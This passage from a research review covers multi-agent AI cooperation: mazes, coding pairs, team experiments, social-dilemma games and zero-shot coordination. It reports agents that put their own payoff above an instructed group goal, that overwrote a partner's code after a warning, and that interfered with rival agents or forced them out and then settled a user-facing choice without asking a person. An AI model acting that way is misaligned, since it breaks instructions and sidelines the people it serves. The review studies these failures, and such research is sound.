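| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

The bonus almost tripled o3's output. Even without it, o3 had nothing to lose by sharing, so it apparently gave weight to its own payoff despite the instruction to maximise the group's. With the bonus, it still completed less than half of what was possible.

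The researchers conclude that protocols help models that lack skill, while bonuses help models that are unwilling to cooperate. But they class GPT-5-mini as unwilling, and the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. The protocol includes an instruction to answer requests, so it can address unwillingness as well as lack of skill.

Hiding information had mixed effects. Weaker cooperators may have stopped comparing themselves with their teammates, but this version also removed each agent's record of its own earlier thoughts, which could itself have changed the agent's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 132 to 112 may be due to chance, since its results varied a lot between runs.

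### What a pair loses

Agents can perform much worse with a partner than alone, even when they have no reason to compete. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from 2025 and earlier on six-by-six mazes. Two copies of a model each receive a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents must agree on each move in ordinary language, within 50 turns. Their score is the share of the route they cover. If the shortest route has eight steps and they end two steps from the goal, they score 0.75.

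Each model also solved mazes alone, first with the complete map and then with both partial maps. The second version is a coordinator baseline, because one agent receives exactly the information that a pair would have to share. About a third of the models did noticeably worse with two partial maps than with the complete map. Nearly all of them did worse again when each partial map went to a different copy of the model.

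Larger models and those trained to reason at length usually scored higher when paired in the maze. Pairs of o3 scored 0.88, GPT-4.1 0.55 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.39, but pairs of the small Grok-3-mini scored 0.90. o3 was therefore among the best partners here, although it came second to last in the information game. The two agents in a maze succeed or fail together, whereas agents in the information game had their own tasks and could see how much revenue each of the others had earned. That difference may have led o3 to bargain.

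Much of the skill lay in the opening message. In one example, o3 began by setting out how to number the rows and columns, then listed every square it could see, while GPT-4.1-mini only proposed a move. Two Grok-3 agents misunderstood each other because one gave the row first and the other read the column first. When o3 played with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second, partly because o3 tended to copy its partner's vaguer style when GPT-4.1-mini opened.

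Davidson and colleagues also had o3 write only the opening message before a copy of the weaker model took its place. This substantially improved the weaker models' scores, although o3 had seen only half the map and couldn't have given away the route. Replacing a weak model with o3 later in the conversation helped less. Designers may therefore be able to get some of the benefit of a stronger model by fixing the notation in advance.

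*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more practical test, programming. It has 652 tasks created from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code. The features can coexist, but in 77% of tasks the reference solutions conflict when merged. The agents work on separate machines, can message each other at any time and may take up to 100 actions each. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The coordinator baseline is one agent that writes both features.

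Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent. Across all five models tested, the average loss was 30%. Two smaller Qwen models lost less, but they seldom succeeded alone, so their success rates had less room to fall. A narrow gap between a pair and a coordinator can therefore mean that both are weak, and a stronger model may form a better team even if its gap is wider.

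Messages between the two agents made their changes easier to merge but didn't raise the success rate. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an exchange in which one agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a conflict. The partner acknowledged the warning but went ahead and overwrote the first agent's code. Other agents left direct questions unanswered or didn't do what they had promised.

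Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, told Stanford HAI that the bottleneck is social intelligence, not coding skill. That is probably part of the explanation, but the study's design also puts pairs at a practical disadvantage, because each agent has to rely on its partner's description of its code, while an agent working alone can always inspect all the code. The researchers suggest screen sharing and more frequent checks on whether the code fits together, which would help even if the agents' social skills stayed the same.

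### Newer models in larger groups

Anthropic compared several newer generations of its own models in August 2026. In one experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. The researchers measured the proportion of proposed changes that the agents merged into the game. They also measured code sharing, or how much of the files an agent worked on was written by others.

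In teams of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Claude Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they merged few of them. Many changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, had both a high merge rate and a fair amount of shared code.

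Keeping to separate files isn't necessarily a failure, since people also divide work to avoid getting in each other's way. But the parts also have to fit together, and neither measure tests that. Every model produced a poor game, with a confusing interface and a pace unsuited to human players. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference to the result, whereas team leads helped Paliskara's agents share a computing budget. It is easier for a lead to cancel low-value jobs than to give a team a sense of what makes a game enjoyable.

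When agents don't depend on one another's work, individual skill is easier to mistake for teamwork. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and had them look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The Mythos Preview team found 266, and the Opus 4.8 team found 41. Mythos Preview agents working separately found only 21, but they used about a quarter as many tokens and searched a narrower area. In the directories both approaches covered, they found a similar number of flaws per token. The forum did let agents specialise and choose where to look, and the two approaches found only 12 of the same flaws.

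Another experiment tested whether groups could use facts that only some of their members had. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, but facts known only to individual members showed that the other was better. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time.

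A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, whatever the model, so the weaker groups must have failed to share the facts or to give them enough weight. These groups did no better than chance. If four members vote at random, at least three choose the better option in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. Performance therefore jumped at the top of the capability range, and a developer who had tested only the weaker models might have concluded that capability barely mattered.

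The largest change appeared in an unintended conflict. Three copies of a model were each told to convert the same program to a different programming language, but weren't told about the others. They couldn't all succeed. Each model was tested in 120 four-hour runs. Agents built on every model at first assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and interfered with their work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent forced out the others or the conflict never ended.

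Runs that ended in a truce could still involve damage. In some Mythos runs, one agent had already won by force before it reversed course and negotiated. At most one of the three users could get the language they requested, and in several runs the agents chose the language through a performance contest instead of asking a person. Anthropic concludes that agents that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better, and can take forceful action sooner. The evidence is also limited because Anthropic was testing its own models, always in teams of identical copies.

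*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models from more than one developer did better in a trading game adapted from research on human teams. Each agent can make one shape cheaply but receives orders only for other shapes, so it has to trade. Under the standard conditions, GPT-5.5 agents ended with an average wealth of 335 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet agents with 285, compared with 173 for two open models, Llama 4 and Qwen3.6. But only a third of the GPT and Claude agents filled all their orders. They didn't need more conversation, since limiting messages left GPT-5.5's wealth unchanged and raised Claude's to 335.

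### Predicting teamwork from simple games

Large team experiments are expensive, so a short game that predicted their results would be useful. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) looked for one in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open-weight models, with up to 70 billion parameters, play six games. The same models then worked in specialised teams with a shared budget to analyse data and write scientific reports.

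In one of the games, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and earn

2 · (lowest effort in the group) − (own effort)

If all choose an effort of 10, each earns 10. If one chooses 0, those who chose 10 lose 10 each. This is a coordination problem because high effort is worthwhile only if everyone makes it.

Another game represents work in which one bad part can ruin the whole. Two groups of five draw tokens from a shared pool of 200 to improve their own parts, and each group's output is

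1,000 · (share of the pool remaining) · q₁ · q₂ · q₃ · q₄ · q₅

where q is the number of tokens a member spent, divided by 10. Both groups must produce at least 50 for anyone to receive the reward of 20. If all ten players spend 6 tokens, output is about 54 and each player gains 14. If one of them spends only 5, its group's output falls to about 46 and nobody is rewarded.

Models that put more effort into the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, and those that invested in joint production also did better than those that played greedily. These associations remained after Kumar and colleagues controlled for several other factors, including general ability. The games were typically 67 times faster than the full team task and used 38 times fewer tokens, which makes them attractive for screening. However, the associations don't show that a cooperative disposition caused the better reports,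 and the results may not carry over to much larger models.

Among the models' characteristics, size was the strongest predictor of cooperation, but its effect was small. On a scale where 0 is the best result for the group and 1 is the selfish equilibrium, a tenfold increase in size moved a model about 0.06 towards the group's optimum. The game mattered far more, so a model can look cooperative in one game and selfish in another. About 64% of results were close to the optimum in the weakest-link game, compared with 0.5% in a game about a shared pool.

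Researchers disagree about whether training a model to reason makes it more selfish. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested seven families of models in a public goods game, where each player gains by letting others contribute. Ordinary models contributed nothing in under 1% of interactions, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed nothing in up to 70%. Kumar and colleagues found no average difference between reasoning and ordinary versions across their six games. Since o1-mini is an early reasoning model, the o1-mini result is better evidence about that model than about reasoning in general.

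Newer models haven't become consistently more or less cooperative either. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games. The models behaved very similarly in coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. OpenAI's final rate matches that of GPT-5 Nano, a very small model, so the fall may partly reflect model size.

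Affonso also looked at games with a known end, where a purely selfish player has no reason to cooperate in the last round. Anthropic's strongest models still cooperated in that round 57% of the time. Google's newest models cooperated throughout these games but always defected when nobody could punish them, so their cooperation may not last if a change in the task removes the threat of punishment.

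Greater capability can harm the group when models are instructed to put individual gain first. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies as code, which then played social dilemmas in populations of up to hundreds of agents. Under such instructions, newer models tended to produce worse outcomes for the group than older ones. We would expect this if better models are simply better at pursuing the goal they are given.

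### Do larger models share worse?

Mori and Johnson make a stronger claim, that greater capability makes agents worse at sharing a limited resource. Their agents play much the same game as Johnson's and often do worse than agents that decide by coin toss.

When identical agents must each decide once, without talking, whether to request a shared resource, they can do no better than flip a coin weighted to suit its capacity, however well they reason. Only randomness can make them choose differently. A model that gives more consistent answers will do worse, because its copies will more often request the resource at the same time. Over many rounds, agents can do better by using past requests to take turns, but they first have to find a convention that gives them different roles.

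Even if larger models do worse in this game, greed may not be the reason. Johnson's related experiment has a similar weakness, because fair coin flips reproduced much of the effect he attributed to sophistication.

Other evidence doesn't show a steady effect of model size in either direction. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of one model play games once, without messages, and found that larger models weren't consistently more successful. It compared their results with an equilibrium benchmark. Pairs usually beat the benchmark, especially when they had to choose the same action, but pairs of open-weight models fell below it when they had to choose different ones. Most teams fell below it once each member had three possible actions.

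### Which failures shrink

Greater capability helps most when agents fail because they don't understand the situation. Stronger models describe a maze more clearly, and the newest ones are better at using a fact that only one member knows and at recognising that a rival is following different orders. Greater capability can also make each member far more productive without removing the conflicts between them. In *COOP²*, teams of six that couldn't communicate scored 691 with GPT-5.4 and 87 with GPT-5.4-mini. The GPT-5.4 teams still scored 15% less than teams of three because the extra agents competed for the same resources.

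Failures caused by agents' goals, or by how similar the agents are, haven't consistently decreased as models have become more capable. They depend more on who developed the model, the payoffs and the instructions than on capability, and a designer can often fix them for less than a stronger model would cost.

The loss from dividing a task seems to lie between these two groups. In Paliskara and colleagues' computing scenarios, replacing Sonnet 5 with Opus 5 more than doubled the results of teams that could exchange messages. As a percentage of what their coordinator achieved, though, those results rose only from 38% to 47%.

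## Does cooperation learned with one set of partners work with others?

Agents that cooperate well with their training partners often fail to cooperate with others, even when all the agents are skilled and share a goal. They may have learned different conventions, which are choices that work only because the rest of the team makes them too, like driving on the left. Language reduces this problem for LLM agents but doesn't remove it.

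### Why self-play produces arbitrary conventions

Developers often train cooperative agents through self-play, in which an agent's partner is a copy of itself. The copy learns whatever the original learns, so an odd habit does no harm as long as both have it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without talking, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1.0 and the tenth is worth 0.9.

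At the start of self-play, both copies pull levers at random. If they happen to match slightly more often on one of the 1.0 levers, that lever earns them more, so they pull it more, and soon they match there every time. A second training run with different random numbers will probably settle on another 1.0 lever. Players from the same run earn 1.0 together, but players from different runs match only about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average.

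Two agents that haven't trained together would do better with the 0.9 lever, because both can see that it differs from the rest. The other nine are indistinguishable, so the agents have no way to agree on one of them. Self-play gives agents no reason to choose the 0.9 lever, because a pair that trains together can settle on one of the other nine and always get 1.0.

### Scoring agents with strangers

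Cross-play measures this weakness by testing agents with partners from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard definitions. Suppose there are S training runs, and J(i, j) is the average score when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j. Then

SP = (1/S) · Σ J(i, i), summed over every i

XP = 1/(S(S − 1)) · Σ J(i, j), summed over every i and j that differ

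gap = SP − XP

In the lever game, self-play agents have a self-play score (SP) of 1.0 and a cross-play score (XP) of 0.11, a gap of 0.89. A small gap alone doesn't show that cooperation works with other partners, because agents that earn nothing with anyone also have a gap of zero.

Hu and colleagues designed a training method, other-play, to raise the cross-play score. It looks for the joint policy

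π* = argmax E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and φ is a random choice from Φ, the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In words, other-play looks for the policies that score best on average after someone has shuffled one player's labels. In the lever game, a shuffle can swap any of the 1.0 levers, so a player that always pulls one of them matches its partner only a ninth of the time. No shuffle can turn the 0.9 lever into a 1.0 lever, so pulling it always earns 0.9. The players give up 0.1 with a familiar partner and gain 0.79 with a stranger.

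Hu and colleagues then tried Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. The five colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them. Hu and colleagues also tested an extra training task in which agents predict whether a card is safe to play or discard. Each average in the table comes from 12 separately trained models.

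| Training | With training partner | With strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents had developed secret codes. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took it as an instruction to play its second. The prediction task alone helped slightly more than other-play alone, probably because it encouraged agents to use hints for the information they give about the cards.

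Twenty people from a board game club also played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with an earlier self-play agent. That self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents from training runs that differed only in their random starting values. Its high score with similarly trained agents didn't carry over to people.

Most researchers still test cross-play by running the same code several times. Wolski and colleagues checked whether small differences in the code would matter. They trained 22 versions of other-play on the game Yokai, with eight runs each, and dropped the 11 versions that played badly even with the partners they had trained with. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the differences in code had no clear effect. But every agent used other-play,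 and the researchers tested only one game. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes a harder test, inter-algorithm cross-play, which pairs agents trained with different algorithms.

Other-play also requires knowing in advance which labels are interchangeable. Cui, Hu and colleagues point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) that this is easy for card colours but hard in general. They instead trained agents at successive levels, each learning to respond to the agent one level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at once and got competitive results. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps other-play but uses learned symmetries, including some that go beyond a change of labels.

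### Two cooks in one kitchen

Much of the research on unfamiliar partners uses the cooking game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simple version in which two cooks, who get the same reward, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it in a dish. The paper compared agents trained by self-play, within a population of other agents, and with a program that imitated people. That program had learned from only about eight recorded games per kitchen.

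Sixty people each played with one of three types of agent in five kitchens. Agents that had practised with imitations of people scored highest in three kitchens and about matched the better of the other two types in the rest. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the other two types usually expected everyone to move in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited for the person to serve its soup while the person filled the bottom one.

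Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human recordings with artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 self-play agents from different random starts and saves a copy of each at the beginning, middle and end of training. A new agent then practises with all 96 copies. The copies follow different conventions because they come from separate runs, and the early ones are also less skilled.

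The new agent did much better when it had practised with less trained copies as well as fully trained ones. With a partner that imitated human play, its team made 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 when it had practised only with fully trained copies. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Also varying the partners' neural networks did not improve the results. In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored higher than agents trained by the other methods, and participants preferred them.

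Practice with many partners prepares an agent only for the ways those partners differ. All 32 partner agents in Strouse's study were trained to deliver as much soup as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a game with a person who wanted to cook only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, so the mixed soups were worth nothing.

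### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

Some of these failures may come from unfamiliar situations rather than conflicting conventions. If a person leaves plates on several counters, an agent may freeze because it has never seen plates there, even though the person's plan is compatible with its own. Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility in 2019, though they thought it unlikely to explain their results.

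*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) first used a guessing game to test whether agents could cooperate with partners they had not trained with. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whether the number is odd or even always shows which animal she saw, so Bob can guess correctly without any agreement about buttons. Agents trained by self-play still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the buttons his own Alice pressed. A Bob that had trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone.

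The researchers then trained ten agents in Overcooked entirely through self-play. In one version, practice games began from positions that had come up when different agents played each other, so an agent saw the situations that arise with strangers but never practised with one. The table shows scores for three of the five kitchens; the other two had almost no gap to begin with.

| Kitchen | Standard training, own partner | Standard training, stranger | Varied starts, own partner | Varied starts, stranger |
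|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations cause most of the gap in Overcooked. This fits the result in Forced Coordination, where agents kept 97% of their score with a stranger, but in the other two kitchens they still lost about a quarter. The varied positions also came from games among the same ten agents that later met in the test, so the strangers' habits weren't entirely new. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested its method, CoMeDi, with 25 people and found evidence for both explanations. CoMeDi did well partly because it discovered several conventions that people use, and partly because its agent coped better when people departed from them.

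### When one cook knows the recipe

Familiarity with more situations isn't always enough, so Gessler and colleagues designed kitchens where one agent has to tell the other the recipe. Each agent sees only the nearby squares, and only one can see the recipe. In the first type of kitchen, that agent can give up some reward to press a button that shows the recipe to its partner. The second type has no button, but the agents learn whether each delivery was correct and can use this to work out what a signal means. In the third, the agent that sees the recipe can reveal it only through the ingredients it chooses.

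This table gives the scores in the simpler kitchen of each type, first with an agent's own partner and then with strangers. Some scores are negative because wrong deliveries can lose points.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid button | 154, −55 | 156, −17 | 122, 4 | 64, 46 |
| Feedback on deliveries | 145, −81 | 161, −55 | 121, −3 | 35, 6 |
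| Showing by example | 172, 36 | 170, 112 | 149, 47 | 22, 1 |

Self-play agents avoided the penalty for using the button by inventing signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. In the first kitchen, Fictitious Co-Play had the smallest gap between its scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners, partly because it scored poorly even with its own partner. The researchers used a fairly small set of practice partners, so more might have helped. Varied starts still made a large difference in the third kitchen, which suggests that unfamiliar situations caused some of the trouble there too.

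No fixed policy can succeed with every stranger in the second kitchen, so an agent has to try a signal, see whether the delivery was correct and adjust. This is closer to ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent joins a group and learns about its teammates as it works, such as a robot joining an existing football team. The methods in the table belong to zero-shot coordination, where agents must work together immediately using policies they prepared separately.

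### Changing the kitchen as well as the partner

Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent in many kitchens so that it would have to learn more general habits. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that agents trained by self-play across many kitchens could work with new partners in new kitchens. This may have worked because a rule such as "always use the top pot" is less useful if the next kitchen has no top pot.

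Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that varied surroundings don't prevent agents from forming conventions. In their foraging task, two agents earn a reward only if they go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions handled new positions well but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained by the researchers' own method.

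That method first trains six partners by self-play across many environments and saves copies of them from different stages of training. A new agent then practises with these copies, again across many environments. It also learns to predict what the game will look like after the next move, which depends on what its partner does. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

In a test with 73 people and two Overcooked kitchens, the new agent scored higher than agents from five other methods, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in those kitchens, whereas agents from four of the other methods had trained separately in each one. The new agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, as if expecting the partner to add the next one. With a less skilled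 partner, it more often used the other pot, where its onion completed a soup.

Zhang and colleagues got better results with people than CoMeDi did, even though their practice partners were less diverse. On an index where 0 means that all partners act alike in the same situation, their partners averaged 0.30 over five kitchens, compared with 0.43 for CoMeDi's. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that more diverse partners are often not enough. Their method blocks some states of the game during training, so the agent experiences the effects of many kinds of imperfect partner without changes to the game itself.

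Zhang and colleagues used the original Overcooked, where both cooks can see everything, and left harder kitchens with hidden information to future work. So their results don't show whether the agent could work with an unfamiliar partner who has to tell it the recipe. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes letting each agent see what its partner is attending to, which might help. Unlike an ingredient placed on a counter as a signal, this needs no prior agreement about what it means.

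### Does language remove the problem?

LLM agents can state a convention in a sentence. They have also learned from overlapping human text, so many names and customs mean the same thing to all of them. People use this kind of shared knowledge to coordinate without talking. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York may both go to the same landmark. The lever game deliberately gives players no such shared knowledge to use.

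There is some evidence from the card game Hanabi that language models can cooperate with a different model. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini agent in teams with one to four o4-mini agents. In teams made only of copies, Grok 3 Mini scored 14.9 and o4-mini 11.3, and the mixed teams scored between the two. By comparison, Hu and colleagues saw scores fall from 23.97 to 2.52 when self-play agents played with new partners. But the language models scored far lower than the self-play agents even with copies of themselves, so they may have relied on fewer finely tuned conventions that a new partner wouldn't share. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* calls its evidence preliminary, and it covers only one pair of models.

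Mixing models can slightly reduce coordination. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared six mixed teams of three with teams made up of copies of a single model. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average. They typically did better on the game's basic tasks, and five of them finished within 0.8 points of the same-model teams overall. In one team, the result also depended on which model had which role. Most teams had only ten runs, so the consistent direction of the effect is more convincing than its exact size.

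Agents' messages also have to settle what each agent will do. In *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), teams given household tasks did worse when they couldn't communicate, especially if they had to pass objects between rooms. Runs in which an agent asked a teammate for a specific action, such as picking up an object, had success rates 12 to 13 percentage points higher than runs without such requests. When all agents could go anywhere, runs with broader assignments, such as giving each agent a room, had success rates 2 points higher than runs without them. When each agent was confined to its own area, runs with broader assignments had success rates 11.5 points lower. These are correlations, and they may arise because harder tasks lead to different conversations.

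Agents that share a language can also have hidden differences in how they use it. The two Grok-3 agents in the maze, for example, became confused because they ordered rows and columns differently. One sentence about notation would have prevented the mistake, but neither agent had identified the need for it.

The case for mixed teams is stronger when members can correct one another's answers. In *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), teams chosen for both the quality of each model and how rarely the models made the same mistakes consistently outperformed teams chosen for quality alone. But the team still has to recognise the better answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), groups did substantially worse than their most expert member on a survival exercise, even when the prompt identified the expert and strongly encouraged the others to defer. That loss comes from how the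 group weighs opinions, so agreeing on conventions wouldn't prevent it.

### Strangers under pressure

It is harder to say how agents would cope with a new partner and a shortage at the same time. Zhang and colleagues changed the partner and the surroundings together, but not the supply of ingredients or the deadline. Liu and colleagues fixed the total number of steps and varied the size of the team, which shows how much performance suffers when more agents share a budget but doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar partners.

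Time pressure and unfamiliar partners could easily make each other worse, because learning a stranger's habits takes time. Suppose two cooks need two wrong deliveries, at 40 steps each, to work out what a signal means. They lose 80 steps, which is a fifth of a 400-step game but four-fifths of a 100-step game. A pair that already knows the signal loses no steps, so a shorter deadline would widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners even if no agent changed its behavior.

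## Can a team recover from a shock or an uncooperative member?

A team can recover from a sudden loss if enough of the resource remains to regrow and the members adjust what they take. In the most complete comparison so far, groups of people recovered much better than groups of LLM agents. An uncooperative member is often harder to deal with, because the harm continues every round and the others may have to give up a lot to stop it.

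### Putting a number on recovery

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, define cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform in the face of events that threaten its joint welfare. To measure it, they run a game with and without a disruption, and compare the two using a measure of welfare such as the number of apples on the trees. The score for one disruption is

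J = (t + F · Δf + G · Δr) / (t + Δf + Δr)

where t is the time before the disruption, Δf is the time from the disruption to the group's lowest point, and Δr is the time from there to the end of the recovery period. F compares the disrupted run with the undisturbed one during the decline, by dividing one total by the other. G does the same for the recovery. A score of 1 means that the group did as well as it would have done without the disruption.

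Suppose an orchard holds 60 apples throughout the undisturbed run. In the other run, a shock at step 100 starts a steady fall to 30 apples at step 150, followed by a steady rise to 54 at step 250. The average is 45 apples during the decline and 42 during the recovery, so F is 0.75, G is 0.70, and

J = (100 + 0.75 · 50 + 0.70 · 100) / 250 = 0.83

If the orchard had stayed at 30 apples after step 150, the score would still have been 0.75. The two scores are close because the 100 steps before the shock count as perfect in both. Even a group that lost every apple at step 100 would score 0.40, so scores are comparable only when the shocks came at the same time.

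When there are two shocks, the researchers multiply the average of the two scores by 1 plus the change from the first to the second, which rewards groups that cope better the second time. A group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.7 · 1.2 = 0.84, while one that scores 0.8 and then 0.6 gets 0.56. Finally, they combine the measures of welfare using the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest. Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3 give 0.6, compared with an ordinary average of 0.75.

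In the researchers' first tests, trained agents generally scored higher than GPT-4 agents when apples disappeared, but GPT-4 agents scored higher when two greedy bots temporarily joined the game. However, the researchers scored each group against its own undisturbed runs. A group that strips its trees anyway can therefore score well, because it has little to lose in a shock.

### People and GPT-4 in the same orchard

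Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, used the same reference level for people and LLM agents to compare them more fairly. They tested groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents, each with and without communication. All the groups played Commons Harvest, the apple game from Melting Pot, on a map with six trees and at most 64 apples. The researchers told the people to collect as many apples as they could, and warned them that a tree disappears when someone takes its last apple.

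A bot harvested unsustainably throughout. The groups also faced one, two or three shocks, each of which removed apples with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%. Every group played all nine scenarios, from the mildest to the harshest. People could send ten-second voice messages, and the LLM agents could write up to 50 words at a time.

Human groups were more resilient than LLM groups at every level of disruption. Communication helped the human groups only modestly, since they were already doing well. It improved the LLM groups' scores throughout, but not to human levels, and the LLM groups' resilience still fell sharply when shocks were both frequent and severe. The LLM groups tended to finish with no apples left.

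The researchers then ran a game that was four times as long, with slower regrowth, using only human players. They left out the LLM groups because those would have emptied the orchard within the first quarter of the game. Groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios. On average, about a quarter of the apples and 60% of the trees remained. The main article doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how much the results depend on a few skilled players.

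Part of the difference in scores between people and LLM agents probably existed before any shock. Each group's level is divided by a common reference, the median of the four groups' typical levels. If that reference is 40 apples, a group that normally keeps 30 and loses none in a shock gets 0.75, while a group that normally keeps 50 and falls to 40 gets 1. The score therefore reflects both recovery and how well a group normally harvests.

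Another difference is that people watched the game on a screen, whereas a program converted each LLM agent's view into characters and then into a short description. An agent that misreads how many apples a tree has can accidentally destroy the tree.

People also seem to have learned more from practice than the LLM agents did, though both played the same sequence of scenarios. The agents answered 20 questions about their play after each scenario and carried the lessons forward in memory, but their results still got worse as the scenarios became harder. Because difficulty always rose with experience, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

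The human advantage doesn't seem to have come from explicit agreements. Human and LLM groups both mostly exchanged information about the orchard, and rarely proposed or agreed on a joint plan. People asked more questions, while LLM agents more often said what they were about to do.

Newer models might do better than GPT-4, but even if their totals matched those of people, the individual agents might behave differently. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares nine open-weight models with people in a Prisoner's Dilemma played on a network. The selected model reproduced the early fall and later levelling-off of human cooperation, but its agents varied less than people did and responded differently to their neighbours' choices.

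### Practising for a shock

Training can expose agents to disruptions before they face them. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, members of the same research group ranked 500 runs of random play by resilience score. They then fitted a reward function that gave higher totals to higher-ranked runs, and trained new agents on a mixture of this reward and each agent's own harvest.

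The main test had two agents, one tree and three shocks in each episode. First some apples disappeared, then regrowth slowed, and later one agent moved at random for 150 steps. The new agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of 500 episodes. They also harvested more than agents trained by two standard methods, so they hadn't preserved the tree by harvesting less.

In a larger orchard with four agents and three trees, they ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for agents rewarded only for their own harvest. Their average resilience score was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for the other agents, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit seems to have come from eating the last apple less often, since no group can recover after that.

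This success depended partly on the designers' knowledge of the game. The best reward function used features they had chosen, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance from the nearest one. Some other versions got high resilience scores by harvesting very little, so the score is best read alongside the harvest.

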